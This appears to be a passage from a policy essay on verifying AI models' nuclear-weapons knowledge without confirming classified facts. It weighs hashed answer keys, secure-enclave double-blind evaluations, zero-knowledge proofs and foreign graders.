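Evaluators could also take models whose training ended before a declassification, ask them about the newly released facts, and check the answers in public. A high score would be evidence that the models had absorbed or worked out facts that were still secret. The sample would be biased toward harmless facts, as with any declassified material, and the test would soon stop being useful because later models could be trained on the answers.

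### Answer keys that nobody can read

Bricman proposed publishing the answer key in hashed form. A hash function turns text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but in practice nobody can recover the text from the string. Websites store passwords this way. Experts would publish readable questions with hashed answers, and a developer would hash the model's answer to see whether it matches.

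The organiser never needs to read the answer key either. Each expert answers the other experts' questions and submits only hashes of their answers. The organiser keeps the questions for which enough hashes match. This works only for short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash.

Anyone can also hash a guess and compare it with the published hash. A yes-or-no question takes at most two attempts, so Bricman recommends obscure answers and a slow hash function. With the settings he describes, one attempt takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker could still try every whole number from 1 to 1,000 in about 17 hours, or in minutes with a hundred cores. Bricman concedes that using a language model to pick the most likely answers first can shorten the search.

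Possible answers to questions about nuclear weapons have often already been published. If the sixteen conflicting accounts of a component in the earlier example were each reduced to a short answer, an attacker could find the one that matched the hashed key in at most sixteen minutes. The key would have given the attacker the same 4 bits of information as an official who pointed to the right account. A cleared expert who contributed to the key would very likely have made a comment under the Department's definition.

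Better engineering won't remove this problem. Bricman wanted to let people verify what they already knew without learning anything new, and the no-comment policy exists to prevent that verification. Mixing a long secret number into each answer before hashing it would defeat guessing, but then only people with the number could grade a model. Officials could still publish the hashes before a test and later give the number to a panel, which could confirm that nobody had changed the answers in the meantime.

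Under Bricman's scheme, developers also grade their own models, so they can misreport the result. A developer worried about regulation could announce a low score.

### Tests inside sealed computers

Secure enclaves address the reporting problem. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of its software. Each party can check the fingerprint before sending anything in, to confirm that the enclave will run only the programs they agreed on.

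In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. Some questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and others from Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

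An earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute used only public material: GPT-2, an old model, and a set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours. The overhead of an enclave depends on the hardware. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, while *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran a small compressed model on a different system, found that enclaves doubled the cost.

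Enclaves could let the NNSA test a model without showing its questions to the developer, and without the developer handing over the model. But both would have to trust the chip manufacturer's lowest-level software, which outsiders cannot inspect, and trust the manufacturer not to collude with the company running the computers. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so keeping the questions secret depended heavily on the chip makers. The Department might not accept that arrangement for Restricted Data. The pilots used questions about ordinary harmful content, so a leak would have spoiled a benchmark without exposing a weapon secret.

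An enclave also does not hide what the result itself reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which each side learns only the final result, but a reader could still subtract one result from another. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on a program that releases one broad rating per model and then deletes everything else. The enclave would enforce this limit, so nobody could secretly get a second score. The signed record could also assure outsiders that the agreed test had run on the agreed model, though they would still have to trust the answer key.

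### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using the idea in disarmament, where an inspector must check that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how it is built.

Marbles can illustrate the principle. A woman has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is below 100. She prepares two buckets, each containing 100 minus that number of marbles. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If she is honest, both buckets contain exactly 100, whatever the secret number was. If the cups differ, she can adjust the buckets to suit one pairing, but the inspector will choose the other pairing half the time. She would pass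 five rounds only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

In the warhead proposal, the cups correspond to a reference warhead and the object under inspection. The buckets correspond to radiation detectors that the owner has preloaded with a secret count. The inspector learns that the two objects match, but this does not confirm any published claim about their design.

For an AI test, the equivalent would be a proof that an announced score came from a particular model and a sealed answer key. Bricman thought such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting results, though he considered the tools immature in 2023. The proof would hide everything except the score, so a reader could still subtract one such score from another.

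The proof also could not show that the answer key was correct. Warhead inspectors could partly solve this problem by choosing their reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. An answer key has no comparable safeguard, so officials could seal a key full of mistakes and the proof would still work.

### Graders outside the American system

A foreign expert who has never had access to American secrets can grade nuclear answers without breaking the no-comment rule. The usual precedent is NOVA's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), an American television documentary by John Angier about how easily someone could design a bomb from unclassified information. A 20-year-old student produced a design for the programme, and a Swedish expert reportedly assessed it. The archive and library entries for the film describe the project but don't mention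 a Swedish expert, so the story needs better evidence before anyone relies on it.

Using foreign graders is plausible, since Sweden had studied building its own nuclear weapons and had people who understood the subject. But such experts are usually bound by their own country's secrecy laws, and those who aren't may know too little to settle the details. American officials also couldn't tell the public whether a foreign grader was right.

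Britain's AI Security Institute has already served as an outside examiner of AI. It was the only non-American body with access to evaluate Claude Mythos, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and within a week it published a warning about the model's hacking ability. Doing the same for nuclear weapons information would be harder, because Britain and the United States share weapons secrets. On its face, the no-comment rule also covers a British agency with access to Restricted Data.

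Publishing individual grades would fail the check applied to the other proposals even if the grader had no such ties. The no-comment rule would not apply to that grader, but a weapon-builder could use a correct confirmation from Stockholm as easily as one from Los Alamos. To avoid helping a weapon-builder, a foreign grader would have to publish only a broad rating, and outsiders could not check that rating any better than they could check an American grader's.
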